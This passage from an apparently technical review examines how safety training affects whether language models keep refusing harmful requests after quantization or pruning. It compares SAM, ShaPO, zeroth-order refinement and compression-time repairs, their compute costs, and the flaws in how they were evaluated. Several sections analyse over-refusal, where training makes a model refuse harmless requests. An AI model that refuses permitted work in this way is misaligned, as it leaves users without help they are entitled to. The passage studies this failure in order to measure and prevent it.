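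The experimenters would compress every model with round-to-nearest, AWQ, GPTQ and a llama.cpp format, and prune it by magnitude at perhaps 20%, 35% and 50% sparsity. They would also test several random errors of matched length to measure how much the shift varies from one error to another. A flat loss has its best chance of helping by reducing that variation. The experimenters should report both the signed change in ASR and its size, because an increase of 10 points and a decrease of 10 average to zero.

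An 8-bit copy of each model is the baseline for accidental changes. Kaya's 8-bit copies showed no significant shifts, and refusal changed by at most 2.6 points in the four from Kadadekar's audit, as scored by the judge. A 4-bit shift no larger than the 8-bit shifts would be weak evidence of damage.

The prompt sets would also need to be larger than usual. If 18% of labels flip at random, going from 300 prompts to 1,200 cuts the standard deviation of the net change from 2.4 points to 1.2. Most of the gains researchers have attributed to flatter safety losses are only a few points, so a test with 300 prompts could easily miss a real benefit or show a false one.

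## What the training costs in compute and helpfulness

SAM's main cost is its second gradient. For each token, a forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, and the backward pass that produces the gradient takes about four. An ordinary training step therefore takes about six operations per weight and a SAM step about twelve. A developer who uses SAM only on every $k$-th step multiplies the training time by

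$$1 + \frac{1}{k}$$

which is 1.2 for $k = 5$. The ratio is slightly lower for DPO, because each step also includes a forward pass through the frozen reference model, and SAM doesn't have to repeat that pass. The count is then 14 operations against 8, or 1.75 times the usual cost, and 1.15 times if SAM runs every fifth step.

### ShaPO's running times

ShaPO perturbs the weights on every fifth step, so it should add 15% to 20%. Yang and colleagues report these times, in minutes, on two H100s (data-centre GPUs):

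| Model | DPO and its variants | ShaPO-T | ShaPO-R | ShaPO-T relative to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 16 | 21 | 30 | 1.3 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 18 | 24 | 35 | 1.3 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 46 | 89 | 99 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44 | 85 | 95 | 1.9 |

Training the two small models took fairly close to the estimated time, but the two larger ones took nearly twice as long as with DPO. Yang and colleagues don't explain why. Their pseudocode computes the weight shift at every step but uses it only at every fifth, so code that followed it literally would need two gradients per step. That would explain the larger models' training times, but it should have doubled the time for the small ones too. Batch size may also matter, because the larger models trained on batches of 32 instead of 128 and so needed four times as many steps for the same data. Any fixed work per step, such as shifting the weights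 and restoring them, would take up more of the total training time.

ShaPO-R adds another 9 to 11 minutes regardless of the model's size. The extra time may be spent scoring the training replies, since every run used the same 7-billion-parameter reward model. The scores don't change during training, so a developer could compute them once and reuse them.

On LLaMA-3-8B, ShaPO-T takes an extra 43 minutes on two GPUs, or about 1.4 GPU-hours. That is around $4 if an H100 costs $3 an hour. Tuning the radius that SAM adds costs more, because each value needs its own training run. Trying five values would take over seven hours on the same machine.

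Yang and colleagues also didn't compare the methods at equal compute. They gave every method the same number of passes through the data, so ShaPO-T trained for almost twice as long as Dr.DPO when it lowered the ASR on LLaMA-3-8B from 4.39% to 2.76%. Dr.DPO might have closed part of that gap with another 43 minutes of training, or it might have overfitted.

### The cost within a whole post-training run

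Developers usually train models to refuse as one part of a longer post-training run, so the extra compute depends on how much of the run uses SAM. If safety examples make up a share $f$ of the training tokens, applying SAM to the safety loss alone multiplies total compute by about $1 + f$. With 5% safety data, this adds about 5%, or 1% if SAM runs every fifth step. Applying SAM to the whole mixture would add 100%. Actual overheads will be somewhat higher because small separate batches use a GPU less efficiently.

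SAM also needs memory to undo its shift of the weights. A spare copy of an 8-billion-weight model takes 16 GB at 16 bits per weight. ShaPO shifts only about 19 million weights in LLaMA-3-8B, so a copy of those takes about 40 MB.

### Zeroth-order refinement

Refinement with two-point steps takes less time, mainly because it uses so few steps. In Liu and colleagues' training of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the 100 ordinary steps took 1,147 seconds and the ten zeroth-order steps took 152 seconds. Each zeroth-order step was slower, at 15.2 seconds against 11.5 for an ordinary step. One two-point estimate needs only two forward passes, which is less work than an ordinary step, but each refinement step combines eight samples.

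Peak memory fell to about a third, from 82.0 to 26.4 thousand MiB, because the method has no backward pass and so doesn't have to store gradients or most intermediate values. This saving helps someone who refines a model that is already safe, but a developer who runs both stages still needs enough memory for the first. Choosing the layers is also a separate stage, which takes at least 64 more evaluations of the safety loss for Llama's 32 layers.

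Tuning also adds compute time. Running all 20 listed combinations of settings for the version that refines every layer would take about 51 minutes, compared with 19 minutes for the safety training itself.

### Cheaper versions of SAM

Researchers soon tried to reduce the computation SAM requires. *Sharpness-Aware Training for Free* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes two early attempts on image classifiers. LookSAM computes the full SAM gradient on every fifth step and reuses the part perpendicular to the ordinary gradient for the next four steps. It uses 40% less computation than SAM, or 1.2 times as much as ordinary training, but it reduces accuracy. ESAM shifts a random subset of the weights and computes the second gradient only on the examples that contribute most to sharpness. It saves up to 30% of SAM's computation on small image collections and 22% on ImageNet, with no loss of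 accuracy.

SAF, Du and colleagues' own method, omits the second gradient. One ordinary step lowers the loss by about $\eta\lVert g\rVert^2$, so a sudden fall in the loss indicates a steep region. SAF discourages such falls by penalizing the difference between the model's current outputs and its outputs on the same examples a few passes earlier. This adds 0.7% overhead. A variant called MESA instead compares the model with a running average of its own weights and adds 15%. Du and colleagues report better accuracy with both methods than with SAM.

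SAF looks hard to use for refusals. It needs several passes over the data and must store old outputs. For 80,000 tokens of refusals and a vocabulary of 128,000, the full set of probabilities would fill about 20 GB. It also pulls the model towards its earlier behaviour, which early in safety training may still include complying with harmful requests. MESA avoids the storage problem but still pulls the model towards its earlier behaviour.

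The newest approach comes from Geetika and colleagues, whose SOMA optimizer builds its shift from quantities that Muon already holds:

$$E = \rho\;\text{orth}\big(G'_{\text{prev}} - \gamma(1-\beta)M\big)$$

Here $G'_{\text{prev}}$ is the gradient from the previous step, taken at the shifted weights, $M$ is Muon's running sum of gradients, and $\beta$ sets how slowly past gradients decay in that sum. Training for $T$ steps then needs $T+1$ gradients instead of $2T$. On nanoGPT, SOMA took 3% more time per epoch than Muon, while the versions with two gradients per step took 2.4 to 2.9 times as long as Muon, so SAM can evidently more than double training time.

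On Pythia-70M, the lower-compute shift kept about half of the two-gradient FP-SOMA's small advantage over Muon, and its perplexity rose 10.55% after 4-bit rounding. On nanoGPT, the rises in perplexity for SOMA and Muon differed by no more than 0.02 percentage points.

Neither paper tests a safety loss. SOMA takes its shift from the previous batch, so on refusal data the shift would be based on different harmful requests from those in the current step. This may not matter much for compression, since rounding applies the same error to every request. Of the compute-saving ideas, only logits-SAM and ShaPO's schedule of perturbing every fifth step have results on refusals. Luo and colleagues tested logits-SAM on uncompressed models.

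### General ability before and after refinement

Liu and colleagues measured perplexity on WikiText-2 and average accuracy on 11 general tasks. The refinement in this table covers all the layers:

| Training | Llama-3-8B perplexity | Llama-3-8B accuracy | Llama-3-8B accuracy, W4A16 | Qwen2-7B accuracy | Qwen2-7B accuracy, W4A16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.28 | 67.8% | 65.3% | 68.4% | 66.2% |
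| 100 ordinary steps | 9.41 | 66.5% | 62.7% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| Then refinement | 9.41 | 66.5% | 63.0% | 68.0% | 67.0% |

The ordinary safety training caused nearly all of the damage, raising Llama's perplexity by 14% and lowering its accuracy by 1.2 points. Refinement then changed almost nothing, unsurprisingly, because it barely alters the uncompressed model.

Safety training also changed how much rounding reduced general ability, but the direction differed between models. W4A16 rounding lowered accuracy by 2.5 points in the original Llama and by 3.8 points in the safety-trained one. In Qwen2, safety training shrank the drop from 2.2 points to 0.9. Llama's other abilities therefore became slightly more sensitive to rounding, even though the same training made its refusals less sensitive.

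These scores can't detect over-refusal. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts encyclopedia text, and general tasks of this kind usually compare the probabilities the model assigns to listed answers. A model that replied "I cannot help with that" to every user could still score well on both.

### Win rates that reward refusing

Yang and colleagues argue that ShaPO doesn't make models overly cautious, because its win rate rises as its ASR falls. But they compute the win rate on prompts from a safety dataset and list it as a safety measure. On LLaMA-3-8B, the nine models in their main comparison rank in almost the same order by win rate as by ASR under MD-Judge. Only DPO and IPO swap places, and their ASRs differ by a quarter of a point. The win rate therefore adds little information about helpfulness. They say one test set, HH-RLHF-Safety, covers the balance between helpfulness and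 harmlessness, but they report only the ASR on it.

Neither the ShaPO nor the refinement experiments measured refusals of harmless requests. This is a serious gap, because refusing more often is an easy way to flatten a safety loss.

### How flattening can cause over-refusal

Let $m$ be the lead of a refusal over a helpful answer. In a two-way choice, the safety loss on a harmful request is $\log(1+e^{-m})$ and the helpfulness loss on a harmless one is $\log(1+e^{m})$. Suppose the model can keep the leads on the two kinds of request 8 apart, and training decides only where to place them. Suppose also that a weight shift within the radius can change any lead by up to 3. With equal weight on both losses, the totals are:

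| Lead on harmful requests | Lead on harmless requests | Ordinary loss | Worst case on safety only | Worst case on both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4 | 0.036 | 0.331 | 0.627 |
| 6 | −2 | 0.129 | 0.176 | 1.362 |

Ordinary training favors the balanced model in the first row. Applying the worst case to the safety loss alone favors the second model, because it has more room before its refusals fail. Both models answer harmless requests before compression, so an ordinary test would find no difference. But if rounding then raised every lead by 3, only the second model would start refusing harmless requests. Applying the worst case to both losses favors the balanced model again, but requires a second gradient on the helpful examples too.

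Without any helpful examples in training, the best solution in this model is to refuse everything, because raising both leads together always lowers the worst-case safety loss. Real training limits this drift somewhat, since it starts from a capable model and stops after a limited number of steps. Still, accuracy on retained answers collapsed in the *DurableUn* experiments, so a model that is robust to rounding may no longer be useful.

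A test for over-refusal should include harmless requests worded like harmful ones, and the arithmetic questions that Xue and colleagues used would be easy to add.

### Spending the effort at compression time

A developer can also leave training alone and change the compression step. Wee and colleagues start from quantizers that multiply each weight matrix by a transformation $T$ and its input by $T^{-1}$. This leaves the full-precision output unchanged but makes the numbers easier to round. They choose $T$ by minimizing

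$$\text{KL}\big(p_{\text{chat}}\,\Vert\,p_Q\big)_{\text{top}} - \alpha\,\text{KL}\big(p_{\text{base}}\,\Vert\,p_Q\big)_{\text{diff}}$$

KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term keeps the quantized model $p_Q$ close to the chat model on the chat model's 500 most likely tokens. The second pushes it away from the base model, which has had no safety training, on the 500 tokens where the chat and base models differ most. At $\alpha = 1$, applying the second term to the whole vocabulary raised perplexity to about 69,000, compared with 8.43 for the restricted version.

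The method takes about 26 minutes for LLaMA2-7B on one A100 (an older data-centre GPU), while OSTQuant, the quantizer it builds on, takes about 22. The compressed model runs no slower. The method needs both the base model and the chat model, along with 128 samples of ordinary text, but it doesn't need safety data.

The benefit is less certain than the drawbacks. SafetyBench scores were higher than OSTQuant's by 2.6 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.8 on LLaMA2-7B and 0.7 on Mistral-7B. The Llama-3.1 score varied unevenly, by up to two points between neighbouring settings, and the reported result uses the best setting. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, so it measures whether a model recognizes unsafe content more than whether it refuses. On LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy on general tasks was 1.1 points lower than with OSTQuant. Wee and colleagues tested only W4A4 (4-bit weights and activations),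 whereas many people who run models at home round only the weights.

*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses quantization to restore refusals that fine-tuning has weakened. It first trains a linear probe for each layer of the original aligned model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, which takes about ten minutes on an ordinary processor. It then tunes the quantizer's scales and clipping limits with 150 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. For harmless prompts, one loss keeps the quantized layer's output close to the original. For harmful prompts, a second loss pushes the activations further to the harmful side of the probe's boundary, where the aligned model would have refused.

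The repair takes about 40 minutes for a 7-billion-weight model on one RTX 4090, a consumer GPU. On a slower A6000 it took 1.4 hours and 7 GB of memory, compared with 14.5 hours and 28 GB for the fine-tuning that caused the damage. The table shows LLaMA2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on data that was 10% harmful:

| Version | Harmful replies | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 44.2% | 48.3% |
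| Repaired, 8-bit weights and activations | 8.7% | 47.8% |
| Repaired, W4A16 | 13.6% | 45.4% |
| Repaired, W4A4 | 2.9% | 28.4% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%, so the low rate of harmful replies at W4A4 comes from a model that has lost most of its ability. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this. They saw the same effect when they tuned the quantizer on harmful prompts alone, where the harmful score fell sharply because the replies had become incoherent. They measure success by harmful replies and task accuracy, so they don't measure over-refusal either.

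A developer can rely on these methods when it makes the compressed copy itself, for instance to serve the model through an API or to publish an official 4-bit version. It then knows the exact rounding error, can count refusals on the finished copy, and can try again if refusals have dropped. It can also pick a safer format, such as GGUF with at least 4 bits, which produced no hidden dangers in Kadadekar's audit. Using extra compute for SAM makes little sense here unless SAM also improves the uncompressed model.

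However, each new format needs its own run and test. Only a change to the training could protect the copies that other people make from the published full-precision weights.
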